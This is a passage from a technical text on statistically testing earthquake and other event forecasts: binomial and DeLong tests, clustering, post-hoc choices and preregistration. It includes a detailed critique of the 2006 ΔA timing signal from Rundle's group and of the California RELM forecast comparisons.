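Both alarms look highly significant when all cells count equally, but neither does with the proper weights. If the rival's true τ is 0.28, the upper limit worked out earlier from errors in the baseline's rates, its p-value would be 0.30.

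The formula adds the probabilities of h hits and every larger number because the probability of exactly h hits can be small even when a forecast does no better than chance. Suppose half the weighted space is under alarm and the forecaster catches 500 of 1,000 events, which is the average expected by chance. The probability of exactly 500 hits is only 0.025 because many other totals are possible. Someone who mistook that figure for the p-value would wrongly call the result significant. The p-value is the probability of 500 or more hits, which is 0.51.

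The M8 algorithm raises alarms for great earthquakes when it finds unusual patterns in smaller ones. Its alarms cover circles with a radius of 668 km, and its operators revise them every six months. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, tested the forward predictions for 1992 to 2009. The alarms caught 10 of the 18 earthquakes with magnitudes from 8.0 up to 8.5, with a τ of 0.325, so p was 0.037. Allowing for uncertainty in the local earthquake rates raised τ to 0.354 and p to 0.064. One more earthquake would have lowered that second p-value to 0.038, below the 5% level, if M8 had caught it, or raised it to 0.094 if M8 had missed it.

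An interval for the hit rate makes this uncertainty easier to see. *ANADEF* (2026), a study of an earthquake alarm method, uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, based on the same binomial distribution. For 4 hits in 10, the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74. According to the study, probability gain, H/τ, becomes unstable when τ is small. For example, a forecaster who catches one event in ten with alarms on 0.1% of the space has a gain of 100, but the interval for that gain runs from about 2.5 to 445.

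### The DeLong test for two ROC areas

The tests above need a fixed set of alarms. To compare the areas under two ROC curves (AUCs) drawn from the same cases, most researchers use the method in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). The method treats the AUC as an average over cases and measures how much the cases vary.

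Each event gets a placement value, which is the share of non-events that it outranks, with ties counting half. Each non-event also gets one, which is the share of events that outrank it. The average over the events is the AUC, and so is the average over the non-events. With two forecasts, each case has two placement values. The steps are then:

1. Subtract the candidate's placement value from the baseline's for every case.
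2. Calculate the sample variance of these differences among the n₁ events, S₁², and among the n₀ non-events, S₀².
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference in AUC, √(S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀).
4. Divide the difference in AUC by its standard error and compare the result, z, with a standard normal distribution.

Two forecasts usually do well or poorly on the same events. Taking differences case by case cancels this shared variation, so the paired test is normally more sensitive than one that treats the two AUCs as unrelated.

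The baseline earthquake map had an AUC of 0.775, and the rival map had an AUC of 0.737. The standard error also depends on which earthquakes each map ranked highly. Suppose the maps ranked them as follows.

| Earthquakes | Baseline group | Rival group | Difference in placement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Top 50 | Top 50 | −0.001 |
| 1 | Top 50 | Bottom 800 | +0.575 |
| 1 | Next 150 | Top 50 | −0.098 |
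| 1 | Next 150 | Next 150 | 0 |
| 1 | Next 150 | Bottom 800 | +0.477 |
| 1 | Bottom 800 | Top 50 | −0.575 |
| 2 | Bottom 800 | Bottom 800 | +0.001 |

The average difference is 0.038, as expected, and its standard error is about 0.10. Three earthquakes account for nearly all the variance, and the 990 quiet cells contribute less than 0.001 of the standard error. The z-value is 0.38 and p is about 0.70, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.16 to 0.23.

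Ten events are too few for this test because the AUC is only approximately normal, and the approximation needs larger samples. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, simulated samples of 10 to 150 cases per group. With fewer than about 25 or 30 per group, DeLong's method and two older ones tended to underestimate the standard error, especially when the forecast separated the groups well. For forecasts with only a few distinct values, DeLong's method did better than Hanley and McNeil's, which usually overestimated the standard error.

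The test also assumes that the cases are independent and that both forecasting rules were fixed beforehand using other data. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated 20,000 comparisons of equally good forecasts for each setting under these conditions. The test's false positive rate was close to the intended 5%, even with 50 events and 50 non-events.

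When the outcome is an amount, such as millimetres of rain, forecasters can test for a difference without first converting the amount to yes or no. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) extends the DeLong test to a measure that, for continuous outcomes, is a weighted average of the AUCs at all possible event thresholds. Because the measure covers every threshold, forecasters also aren't tempted to pick the one with the most flattering result.

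### Adding a predictor to the baseline

Many candidate models add a new predictor to the baseline, such as a suspected precursor added to past earthquake rates. Statisticians call the two models nested, because the larger model becomes the smaller one when the new predictor's coefficient is zero. Researchers often fit both models to one dataset and then run the DeLong test on the same data, which gives badly misleading results.

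Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated this practice with 500 cases. When the new predictor was useless, the DeLong test was significant in at most 0.6% of simulations instead of the expected 5%. A test this conservative also misses real improvements. In one setting with a useful predictor, the DeLong test detected the improvement in 10% of simulations, while the likelihood ratio test, a standard test of whether a predictor improves a model's fit, detected it in 60%. Published studies show the same conflict. In a prostate cancer study, body mass index was a significant predictor (p = 0.001), but the increase in AUC was not significant (p = 0.6).

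Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, give two reasons why the test is unreliable when one model adds a predictor to the other. First, the fitted scores all depend on the same estimated coefficients, so they lack the independence that the variance formula requires. Second, the sign of the new coefficient is fitted to the data. A useless predictor gets a positive coefficient if it happens to go with more events in the data, and a negative one if it happens to go with fewer. The AUC therefore usually rises either way, whereas the test assumes that it falls half the time. In one set of simulations with a useless predictor, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, instead of 0 and 1.

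Doyle-Connolly and Michael, in *Nonparametric Estimation of the AUC of an Index with Estimated Parameters*, use placement values to explain the problem. If the new predictor is useless, the two models become identical as the sample grows. Their placement values then cancel, and the small difference that remains does not follow a normal distribution, however large the sample.

Researchers disagree over whether fresh test data solve the problem. Seshan and colleagues argue that they do not, because a useless predictor will still get a small coefficient by chance, which adds noise to the larger model's forecasts and lowers its AUC on new data. The hypothesis that the predictor adds no useful information is then different from the hypothesis that the two models have equal AUCs. In their simulations with separate test data, the false positive rate ranged from 2% to 9%. Chen and colleagues accept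 that the hypotheses differ but consider the DeLong test valid for comparing how two finished models would perform in use.

Both arguments seem right, and the choice of test depends on the aim. The likelihood ratio test on the fitting data is more sensitive for detecting whether a precursor carries any information beyond past rates. The DeLong test on later data is more relevant to whether an agency should replace its present map with a new one, because an informative precursor can still make the map worse if there are too few events to estimate its coefficient well. The likelihood ratio test is also less reliable when there are few events. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 30 events, 60 non-events and 16 predictors, it gave false positives 10% of the time.

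In cross-validation, researchers leave out each part of the data in turn and forecast it from the rest. This creates another form of dependence between errors, because each case helps train the models that forecast the other parts. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models in this way and found that 97% used tests that ignore the dependence. On one dataset, the DeLong test after tenfold cross-validation gave false positives 21% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times and treating the results as new evidence raised the rate to 77%.

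### Aftershocks, storms and crises

Events often come in clusters, such as aftershocks, tornadoes from one storm system or the months of a financial crisis. A forecast that predicts one event in a cluster will probably predict most of the others.

Suppose forecast A caught ten earthquakes that forecast B missed, and B caught none that A missed. If all ten are independent, p is 0.002. But if they belong to two aftershock sequences, the evidence is closer to a 2-to-0 split, for which p is 0.5.

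Luen and Stark show how easily clustering can produce a spuriously significant result. Their rule raised an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicting another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. They applied it to a worldwide catalogue of 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. To avoid easy credit for aftershocks, they counted a success only if no larger earthquake had struck nearby in the previous 21 days. The rule had 85 successes. They then kept the alarms fixed and made 1,000 new catalogues by shuffling the earthquake times, as some published tests do. No shuffled catalogue gave more than 48 successes, so p was below 0.001.

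The rule requires no knowledge of earthquakes except that they cluster. It passes because shuffling destroys the clusters, and because real alarms would have come at other times if the earthquakes had. Luen and Stark conclude that researchers should leave the earthquake record unshuffled and compare a serious method with a simple rule like this one. Such a rule is a persistence baseline, which is as necessary for short-term earthquake alarms as place-by-place averages are for ten-year maps.

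Some seismologists instead remove aftershocks before testing by deleting smaller earthquakes within a set time and distance of each larger one. Luen and Stark warn that results are sensitive to the removal method, and that the remaining earthquakes can be more evenly spaced than independent events would be.

Block resampling keeps all the events and allows for clustering:

1. Divide the record into blocks long enough to contain whole clusters, such as an aftershock sequence, a storm or a crisis with the quiet years around it.
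2. Draw blocks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original record.
3. Score both forecasts on this new record and take the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% interval.

Each draw has to use the same blocks for both forecasts, so that the comparison stays paired. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies the same principle to surveys, where people from one area tend to resemble each other. It recalculates both AUCs in each resample and uses the spread of their differences to measure uncertainty.

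Blocks that are too short split clusters and make the interval too narrow, but very long blocks leave few to draw from. When events such as storms cover many districts at once, each block should include the whole map for a period, because resampling districts separately would break up the storms.

With three crises in three blocks, resampling can draw only ten different combinations, so the resulting interval means little. An alternative for small numbers is to swap the two forecasts' labels at random within each block and see how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With six blocks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, the same as for a 6-to-0 split of single events. A record with 30 quarters of recession in six separate recessions can therefore just reach significance if one forecast does better in all six.

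### Choices made after seeing the results

All the p-values so far assume that the analyst chose the alarms, the region and the scoring rule without looking at the test outcomes. If the analyst tries several versions and keeps the best, the score will be too high and the p-value too low.

The alarm threshold is the setting most often chosen after seeing the results. Suppose a forecast with no skill ranks a very large number of cells in random order. If the analyst picks the threshold with the highest PSS once the events are known, that PSS will average 0.18 with ten independent events and 0.06 with 100, instead of zero.

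*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* tries to set a safe minimum for H − τ by finding the smallest value that passes the binomial test at each alarm size and taking the largest of these. With ten earthquakes and a 5% significance level, this minimum is about 0.31, which is strict enough if the alarm size is fixed in advance. But a random ranking will exceed 0.31 somewhere along its curve about 12% of the time, so an analyst who searches the whole curve would need a minimum of about 0.37.

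The direction of the ranking can also be a hidden choice. If an analyst does not know in advance whether high or low values of a measurement indicate danger, they can turn an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6 by reversing the ranking. With ten earthquakes among 1,000 cells, a worthless measurement would have an average AUC of about 0.57 if the analyst always chose the better direction. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then give false positives 10% of the time.

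Choosing the region and F_max afterwards has a similar effect. An analyst who tries five regions and four values of F_max runs 20 tests. If the tests were independent, a worthless forecast would pass at least one 64% of the time. If they overlap, the probability is lower but still well above 5%.

Even the number of hits can depend on how the alarms are interpreted. Reverse Tracing of Precursors is another earthquake alarm method, and Zechar and Zhuang tested whether its alarms did better than a random selection of the same alarms. Molchan and Romashkova report that a loose interpretation gave six successes and a p-value of 0.0001, while a strict one gave two successes and a p-value of 0.94.

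The simplest correction for several tries is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tries. With 20 tries, p has to be below 0.0025, so the winner needs a split of 10 to 0 instead of 6 to 0. This is stricter than necessary when the tries overlap. A more exact method is to repeat the whole search on each randomised version of the data and compare the best real result with the best random ones. Either correction works only if the analyst counts every version tried, including those left out of the paper.

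Testing on held-out data removes the need for a correction. The forecaster makes all the choices on an earlier part of the record and scores the final version once on a later part. The gap between the two parts should be long enough that no crisis or aftershock sequence runs across it. A held-out period is good for only one test, because a forecaster who sees a poor result, adjusts the method and tries again has started to fit the test data.

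### Forecasts registered before the event

A forecaster who tests a method on historical data already knows roughly what happened, and no statistical correction can fully remove this weakness. Someone who designs an earthquake forecasting method today knows where the large earthquakes of the past 20 years struck, and may favour ideas that fit them even without running a formal test.

A prospective test avoids this because the events have not happened yet. The forecaster deposits the forecast, or the program that will produce it, with someone else before the test begins. The deposit should also specify the region, the period, the event definition, the source of the event data, the baseline and the scoring rule. Otherwise the choices just described can still be made after the results are known. Even for M8's forward predictions, Molchan and Romashkova considered two magnitude ranges. The wider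 one, from 8.0 to 8.7, gave 11 hits in 21 earthquakes and a p-value of 0.047, compared with 0.037 for the narrower one.

The main drawback is the wait for events, particularly great earthquakes. Testing over a larger region provides more events sooner, but a method that works across the world may not work in the place where an agency wants to use it. Registration also does not prevent selective reporting. If 20 teams register worthless forecasts, at least one will probably pass at the 5% level, so someone needs to publish the results of all 20.

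### No significant difference is not equality

With few events, a p-value above 0.05 usually means only that the data were too few to settle whether two forecasts differ, though it is often taken to mean that they are equally good. Suppose that when only one of two forecasts catches an event, the true probability that it is forecast A is 70%. With 12 such events, the paired test has only a 25% chance of reaching significance, and it would need about 50 for an 80% chance. Molchan and Romashkova make the same point about earthquake alarms, where failing to show that a method beats random guessing does not prove the method trivial.

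To show that two forecasts are practically equal, an analyst must choose a margin in advance, such as 0.02 in AUC, and then show that the difference is smaller. The usual method is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference and claim practical equality only if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. To show only that a simple baseline is not much worse than a more complex candidate, the analyst subtracts the baseline's AUC from the candidate's and checks that the upper limit of the interval is below 0.02.

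Standard software includes such tests. The NCSS manual *Comparing Two ROC Curves* describes them for AUCs from separate groups of cases, but forecasts scored on the same cases need a paired version. For nested models, *Inferential Methods to Assess the Difference in the Area Under the Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2015) provides one test of whether the difference in AUC is zero and another of whether it is smaller than a chosen margin.

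Showing equality generally takes far more events than showing a large difference. In the DeLong example, ten earthquakes gave a standard error of 0.10. If further earthquakes varied as much and the observed difference were exactly zero, it would take about 660 earthquakes to bring the 90% interval within 0.02 of zero.

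## Mean activity against change in activity in California earthquakes

The difference between two forecasts' ROC areas, ΔA, normally shows which one ranks places better. In 2006 a group led by John Rundle at the University of California, Davis, used its sign as a warning of large earthquakes, recalculating ΔA as the earthquake record grew. They considered a large earthquake more likely whenever a map of mean activity had a larger ROC area than a map of changes in activity.

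Holliday and colleagues published the idea twice in 2006. The "Pierce function" comes from their short letter in *Physical Review Letters*. A longer companion paper, *Using earthquake intensities to forecast earthquake occurrence times* (Holliday, Rundle and colleagues, 2006), describes the method step by step and adds a test on Sumatra.

### The two maps

Both maps use the same data. The group divided the area from 32° to 40° north and 125° to 115° west into cells of 0.1°. Each cell is about 11 km across, roughly the length of fault that breaks in a magnitude 6 earthquake. A grid over the whole rectangle has 8,000 cells. They counted earthquakes since 1932, leaving out those below magnitude 3 because the catalogue does not record them completely.

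The relative intensity (RI) map shows each cell's share of all earthquakes from 1932 to a date t₂. This mean-based baseline assumes that large earthquakes will happen where small ones have been most frequent.

The pattern informatics (PI) map ranks cells by how much their activity changed in the 13 years before t₂. Holliday, Nanjo and colleagues (2005) set out the steps in *Earthquake forecasting and its verification*:

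1. Let t₁ be the date 13 years before t₂, and choose a base date between 1932 and t₁.
2. Calculate each cell's mean rate of earthquakes from the base date to t₁, and again from the base date to t₂.
3. Standardize both rates by subtracting the mean over all cells and dividing by the standard deviation across cells.
4. Subtract the earlier standardized rate from the later one to get the cell's change.
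5. Repeat this for every possible base date and average the changes, which reduces noise.
6. Square the average, so that a fall in activity counts as much as a rise.

Three invented cells show how the two maps can disagree. The base date is 1940, t₁ is 1980 and t₂ is 1993. The mean rate across cells is 0.1 earthquakes a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, in both periods.

| Cell | Earthquakes 1940–1980 | Earthquakes 1980–1993 | Total (RI) | Change | Change squared (PI) |
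|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly active | 4 | 17 | 21 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| Newly quiet | 40 | 0 | 40 | −1.2 | 1.5 |

The RI map ranks the steady cell first and the newly active cell last, and the PI map does the opposite. The two maps are much more alike on real data. Holliday and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the PI map was "quite similar to the RI map", so ΔA is usually a small difference between two similar rankings.

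The companion paper's equations don't work as written for anyone who wants to repeat the 2006 work. They use total counts instead of rates. The count from the base date to t₂ minus the count from the base date to t₁ is the number of earthquakes in the last 13 years, whatever the base date, so the equations would map recent activity instead of change. A later equation divides by the sum of the standardized changes, which is zero. The group's program presumably used rates, as in 2005.

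### A window measured in earthquakes

To find ΔA at a date t, the group tested both maps on the earthquakes between t₂ and t. They chose t₂ by counting back a fixed number of earthquakes rather than years. They reasoned that earthquakes mark the build-up and release of stress, so counting earthquakes is a better way to measure time than counting years.

They did not know which magnitude threshold to use when testing the maps, so they used 21, from 3.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. The number of earthquakes in the window follows the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which means earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

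| Magnitude threshold | Earthquakes in the window |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,000 |
| 3.1 | 794 |
| 4.0 | 100 |
| 5.0 | 10 |

Each of these numbers should accumulate in about the average time between magnitude 6 earthquakes. Northern California had 12 such earthquakes and southern California had 10 between 1960 and 2005, according to the companion paper, so the windows should average about four or five years. After a large earthquake, aftershocks can fill them much sooner.

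For each threshold, the group drew both ROC curves, measured the areas under them up to F_max and subtracted the PI area from the RI area. They averaged or added the 21 differences to get a single value for the date. A positive value counted as a warning that large earthquakes were likely.

The calculation uses only earthquakes up to date t, so someone could have run it in real time. But it measures how well two maps did over the past few years. Any link between that performance and the next large earthquake is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

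The differences were also small. The companion paper's graph for northern California shows the total difference over all 21 thresholds on a scale from −3 to 3, so the average difference per threshold was never more than about 0.14. At the highest threshold, each difference is based on ten earthquakes, and ten earthquakes gave a standard error of 0.10 in the earlier DeLong example. Averaging over the thresholds removes less of this noise than it would if each threshold used separate earthquakes, because an earthquake of magnitude 5 counts at all of them.

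### Why the mean map's lead might mean danger

The PI map does well when earthquakes strike where activity has recently changed, and the RI map does well when they strike where activity has always been high. A positive ΔA therefore suggests that small earthquakes are occurring at their usual places and rates. The group calls this a period of suppressed fluctuations.

Rundle gave the simplest account of why that might be dangerous in *Predicting the Timing of Major Earthquakes* (2006), a press release from the university. Bursts of small earthquakes die down when the stress in the rock becomes more even. A rupture that starts in evenly stressed rock can spread further before it stops, so the next earthquake is more likely to be a large one. (The release describes the small earthquakes as magnitude 3 or less, whereas the papers used only magnitude 3 and above.)

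The companion paper offers two other explanations. One comes from statistical physics, where some researchers compare a fault system to a material close to a phase change. In one family of these models, the crust must be outside the critical region, where fluctuations are smaller. That would explain weak fluctuations in general, but it explains less clearly why they weaken shortly before a large earthquake.

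The other explanation is that activity in the region first falls below its usual level, which favours the PI map, and then quickly returns to normal, which favours the RI map. Seismologists have reported that this pattern preceded some large earthquakes. It at least gives the right order of events, but Holliday and colleagues note that it seems to require a certain arrangement of faults and may not appear everywhere.

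The hypothesis in the companion paper is only that the gap between the two curves will undergo a "precursory and systematic change" before a major earthquake. This would be equally consistent with negative values being the warning sign. The physical arguments favour positive values, but the group published them together with the results, so they are not an independent prediction.

### Seven episodes out of eight

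The group calculated ΔA from the start of 1960 to the end of 2005 and compared it with the earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above. They grouped these into episodes, so that four earthquakes in eastern California between 25 and 27 May 1980 count once. The letter reports these results:

| | Northern California | Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with ΔA above zero | 36.8% | 19% |
| Episodes during or at the end of a positive interval | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
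| Stated probability of chance agreement | 0.46% | 0.0058% |

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution. For the north, the probability of exactly seven successes in eight is 8 × 0.368⁷ × 0.632, or 0.46%. Replacing 0.368 with 0.19 and 0.632 with 0.81 gives 0.0058% for the south. Both figures mistakenly leave out the chance of eight successes, but this makes little difference here, since including it gives p-values of 0.50% and 0.0060%.

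A discrepancy between the two papers is harder to explain. In the companion paper, Holliday and colleagues write that every northern episode fell in a positive interval or ended one, and they give a probability of 0.19%. If 36.8% of the time is positive, the probability would be 0.034% for eight out of eight episodes and 0.012% for nine out of nine. Their figure of 0.19% is the probability of exactly eight out of nine.

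The number of episodes is also uncertain. The text mentions 12 northern earthquakes, but the paper's table lists only 21 for the whole state, 11 of them northern. Those 11 make eight episodes, or nine if the missing earthquake was separate from the others. Even with nine, one episode must have been a miss for 0.19% to be right. All these versions are consistent with the "less than 1%" in both abstracts, but they are different results.

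### Earthquakes at the edge of an interval

Both papers count an episode as a success if it fell inside a positive interval, and also if it ended one. The second rule is reasonable if ΔA was positive the day before the earthquake and the aftershocks then turned it negative. Aftershocks probably have this effect, because they quickly fill a window that holds a fixed number of earthquakes. But if ΔA had already turned negative before the earthquake, the warning was over and the episode should count as a miss.

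Neither paper states how many of the successes were at an edge. The table below gives the probability of at least the stated number of successes if some of the successes at an edge should have been counted as misses.

| Episodes in a positive interval | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.50% | 0.006% |
| 6 of 8 | 3.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 of 8 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 4 of 8 | 33% | 4.8% |

Two doubtful cases would make the northern result unremarkable. The southern result would barely remain notable with three. A strict rule would count an episode only if ΔA was positive when calculated from data ending the day before the main shock.

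### How much clustering explains

The binomial formula assumes that the episodes are independent, but large earthquakes cluster and the signal changes slowly. If the windows average about four years, the 46-year record contains only about a dozen non-overlapping windows. Five of the eight northern episodes happened between May 1980 and October 1989. A single positive interval covering those nine and a half years, a fifth of the record, would have included all five, but they would have entered the formula as five separate coincidences.

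One way to judge the effect is to try a rule that needs no maps. After any earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in one half of the state, raise an alarm in that half for four years. With the earthquakes in the companion paper's table, the rule does as follows:

| | Time under warning | Episodes caught |
|---|---|---|
| North, ΔA above zero | 36.8% | 7 of 8 |
| North, four-year rule | 41% | 6 of 8 |
| South, ΔA above zero | 19% | 7 of 8 |
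| South, four-year rule | 53% | 3 of 8 |

In the north, the rule does almost as well as ΔA. It misses only the episodes of May 1980 and December 2003, which came after long quiet periods. The comparison favors the rule, because a four-year alarm happens to suit these dates and a three-year alarm would have caught only four episodes. Even so, the comparison shows that clustering alone could produce most of the northern result. Luen and Stark's aftershock rule passed a significance test for much the same reason.

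Clustering does not explain the southern result, since the four-year rule does no better there than random alarms. ΔA did far better with much less time under warning, which makes the south the best evidence for the signal. However, the eight southern episodes include the earthquakes of 23 April and 28 June 1992 as separate events, although they were only about 30 km apart. If both were successes, counting them as one changes the result to six out of seven and raises the probability from 0.006% to 0.028%.

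A more suitable test would shift the ΔA series in time relative to the earthquakes, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and count the successes at each shift. This keeps the lengths of the positive intervals and the clustering of the earthquakes. If many shifts gave seven successes, the real result would be weak evidence of skill. Neither 2006 paper reports such a test.

### The division of the state and other choices

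Holliday and colleagues first calculated ΔA for California as a whole. Many of the large earthquakes fell in positive intervals, but the group describes the result as noisy, with some events missed. They then divided the state near 36° north and got the results above.

Holliday and colleagues based the dividing line on the faults, the pattern of seismicity, the positions of past large earthquakes and what was easy to include in the analysis. The line was not exactly at 36°. The totals for each half add up only if the San Simeon earthquake of 2003 and the Parkfield earthquake of 2004, both slightly south of 36°, count as northern. They admit that the choice brought "subjective prejudice" into the analysis and that the method needs a universal procedure for setting boundaries.

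Dividing the state further made the results worse. Smaller regions have fewer earthquakes, so the windows sometimes reached back almost to the start of the record. The group could conclude only that the northern signal most likely came from the area between 37° and 39° north, west of the Central Valley.

The change interval was another choice. The 2006 papers use 13 years and describe this as consistent with earlier work, but the 2005 paper's main example uses 10. In *A RELM earthquake forecast based on pattern informatics*, Holliday, Chen and colleagues used more than 20 years to forecast where earthquakes would occur in California. The companion paper also lets the highest magnitude threshold depend on the region and the catalogue.

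The most puzzling choice is F_max, which is about 0.2 in the letter and 0.9 in the companion paper. Both papers define it as the F at which the curve's slope falls to 1, which is normally where the PSS peaks. At F = 0.9 the PSS cannot exceed 0.1, because H cannot exceed 1, so a map whose PSS peaked there would have almost no skill at any F. In the group's own 2005 test, both maps had a PSS above 0.6 with only 2.5% of the cells under alarm, so the limit of 0.9 cannot have come from the stated rule.

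With a limit of 0.9, most of the area comes from alarms over a large part of the state, including thousands of cells with little or no recorded activity. Changing the limit this much can reverse the sign of ΔA, as it did for the two invented earthquake maps. Yet both papers give the same shares of time with positive ΔA, 36.8% and 19%. Perhaps the sign did not depend on the limit, or one of the papers gives the wrong limit. If the group had shown results for several limits, readers could tell which.

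These choices make the stated probabilities weaker evidence. If the group had only two reasonable options for each of four settings, there would be 16 versions of the test. A Bonferroni correction would raise the northern p-value from 0.5% to about 8% and the southern one from 0.006% to about 0.1%. The southern result would still be significant, but the correction assumes the original p-value was right, and that p-value depends on the edge cases and on independence between episodes.

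### Two earthquakes off Sumatra

The companion paper applies the same method to Sumatra, using 1° cells and earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above. From 1980 to May 2006, the region had two earthquakes of at least magnitude 8. The first, of magnitude 9.0, caused the Indian Ocean tsunami on 26 December 2004, and the second, of magnitude 8.6, struck on 28 March 2005. ΔA was negative for most of the period and turned positive about a year before the 2004 earthquake.

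Holliday and colleagues suggest that the method may work in other parts of the world. But the second earthquake came three months after the first and about 180 km away, so the two probably count as one episode by the standard they used in California. If ΔA stayed positive from late 2003 until the end of the record, it was positive about 9% of the time. A single episode would then have about a 9% chance of falling in that interval, so the result is weak evidence even before allowing for the choice of region, cell size and thresholds. In this test, F_max was 1, and the PSS of any map is zero at that value.

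### The public warning and later work

Holliday and colleagues called their results promising but in need of refinement and more testing. Besides the problem of boundaries, they wanted to understand how the signal depends on the magnitude thresholds in regions with different faults and catalogues. They also noted that ΔA was positive in both northern California and Sumatra at the time.

The press release of December 2006 was bolder, suggesting that it could be possible to forecast major earthquakes to within two or three years. It also stated that northern California was at higher risk than southern California. This is almost a registered forecast, but it lacks a probability, a magnitude range, an end date and a criterion for failure.

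Northern California had no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the three years after the release. The next large earthquake, of magnitude 7.2, struck in April 2010 at the southern end of the map, just across the Mexican border. That doesn't refute the method, because a higher risk does not guarantee an earthquake, and ΔA in the south could have turned positive between 2006 and 2010. Checking ΔA would require continuing the calculation with the 2006 settings, and nobody seems to have published the result.

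In the 2007 conference abstract *Space-Time Clustering and Correlations of Earthquakes*, Holliday repeated the estimate of less than 1% and proposed a physical measure of the fluctuations, but mentioned no new test. A prospective test would now be fairly easy, because the years since 2005 played no part in the original choices. It would need a fixed boundary, a single F_max, a strict rule for edge cases and a comparison with a simple clustering rule.

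Rundle's group has since turned to other signals. *From Earthquake Nowcasting to Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a filter that turns small earthquakes into a time series resembling the build-up and release of stress. A machine learning method adjusts the filter to improve its ROC skill, so a fair test would need earthquakes that were not used in the adjustment. Rundle, Baughman and colleagues (2025) convert the number of small earthquakes since the last large one into a forecast in calendar time. Their method still measures time in earthquakes, but it starts from a count rather than a comparison of two maps.

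## Earthquake forecasts tested against maps of past earthquakes

Rundle's group designed the pattern informatics (PI) map to forecast where earthquakes would strike, and later used it to judge when. In 2002 they published a map of California hotspots, cells in which they expected earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2000 and 2010. By the end of 2005, 16 of the 18 earthquakes of that size had struck in hotspots (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012, *Evaluating the RELM Test Results*). But earthquakes recur in the same places, so a map of mean activity might have forecast them just as well.

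### Three maps of California

Zechar and Jordan used the same ten-year experiment to compare the PI map with the mean-based relative intensity (RI) map and with the US Geological Survey's National Seismic Hazard Map, which combines smoothed past earthquakes with information about known faults. The RI map was the reference, so they measured the size of each alarm by the share of earthquakes that RI forecast there. Neither PI nor the hazard map did significantly better than RI. PI's many hits are therefore not good evidence that changes in activity help to locate earthquakes. A small benefit is still possible, because a test with so few earthquakes would probably miss it.

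Nanjo (2011), in *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm*, repeated the analysis with the same data and program but used the hazard map as the reference. This time, RI and PI both did significantly better than the map over the part of the Molchan diagram where alarms cover at least half the earthquakes.

The two results are compatible. Zechar and Jordan found no evidence that the hazard map improves on RI, and Nanjo found evidence that RI improves on the hazard map. PI's lead over the hazard map doesn't support the idea of mapping changes, because RI, which doesn't use them, also had a significant lead.

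The choice of reference matters because its rates weight the alarms. When the hazard map is the reference, RI gets a lot of credit for earthquakes in places where the hazard map's rates are fairly low. If RI is the reference instead, other maps get credit only for earthquakes in places where RI's rates are low.

Two maps can even beat each other significantly. Suppose map A puts 60% of earthquakes in the north and 40% in the south, map B puts 40% in the north and 60% in the south, and 100 independent earthquakes then split equally between the two regions. An alarm based on B covers the south and catches 50 earthquakes where A forecasts 40 (p = 0.03). An alarm based on A covers the north and catches 50 where B forecasts 40, with the same p-value. This happens because the true rates lie between those of the two maps. Beating a reference map shows that some of its rates are wrong, but not that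 the other map is better overall.

The hazard map may have scored poorly partly because of its purpose. Engineers use it to prepare for shaking from large earthquakes, including those on faults that have been quiet for a long time, so a few years of mostly moderate earthquakes are a weak test of it.

### The California contest of 2006–2010

The Southern California Earthquake Center set up a working group on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), which ran a forecasting contest. Eight teams entered 19 forecasts before January 2006, each giving the expected number of earthquakes in each 0.1° cell over the next five years. By the end of 2010, 31 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95 had struck in 22 of the 7,682 cells.

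Sachs and colleagues, whose team included three of PI's developers, compared the five forecasts that covered the whole region and differed in where they expected earthquakes. To separate location from total number, they gave each cell the score

22 × (earthquakes forecast in the cell) / (earthquakes forecast in all cells).

They then averaged this score over the 22 cells that had earthquakes. A forecast with equal rates in every cell would score 22/7,682, or 0.0029, and a perfect forecast would score 1. The table also gives the geometric mean of the same scores, calculated from their published values.

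| Forecast | Main basis | Mean score | Geometric mean | Cells with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmstetter | Smoothed past earthquakes | 0.0284 | 0.0152 | 4 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer | Local magnitude distributions | 0.0266 | 0.0077 | 6 |
| Holliday | PI hotspots, RI elsewhere | 0.0245 | 0.0101 | 8 |
| Bird and Liu | Movement of the crust | 0.0153 | 0.0089 | 3 |
| Ebel | Average rates in 3° squares | 0.0151 | 0.0102 | 1 |

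Sachs and colleagues conclude that the best forecasts were about ten times better than random. Their random forecast gives every cell the same rate, which is easy to beat in a state where most earthquakes occur in a few areas. Helmstetter's forecast, which came first on both averages, is a more useful baseline because it is itself a mean-based map.

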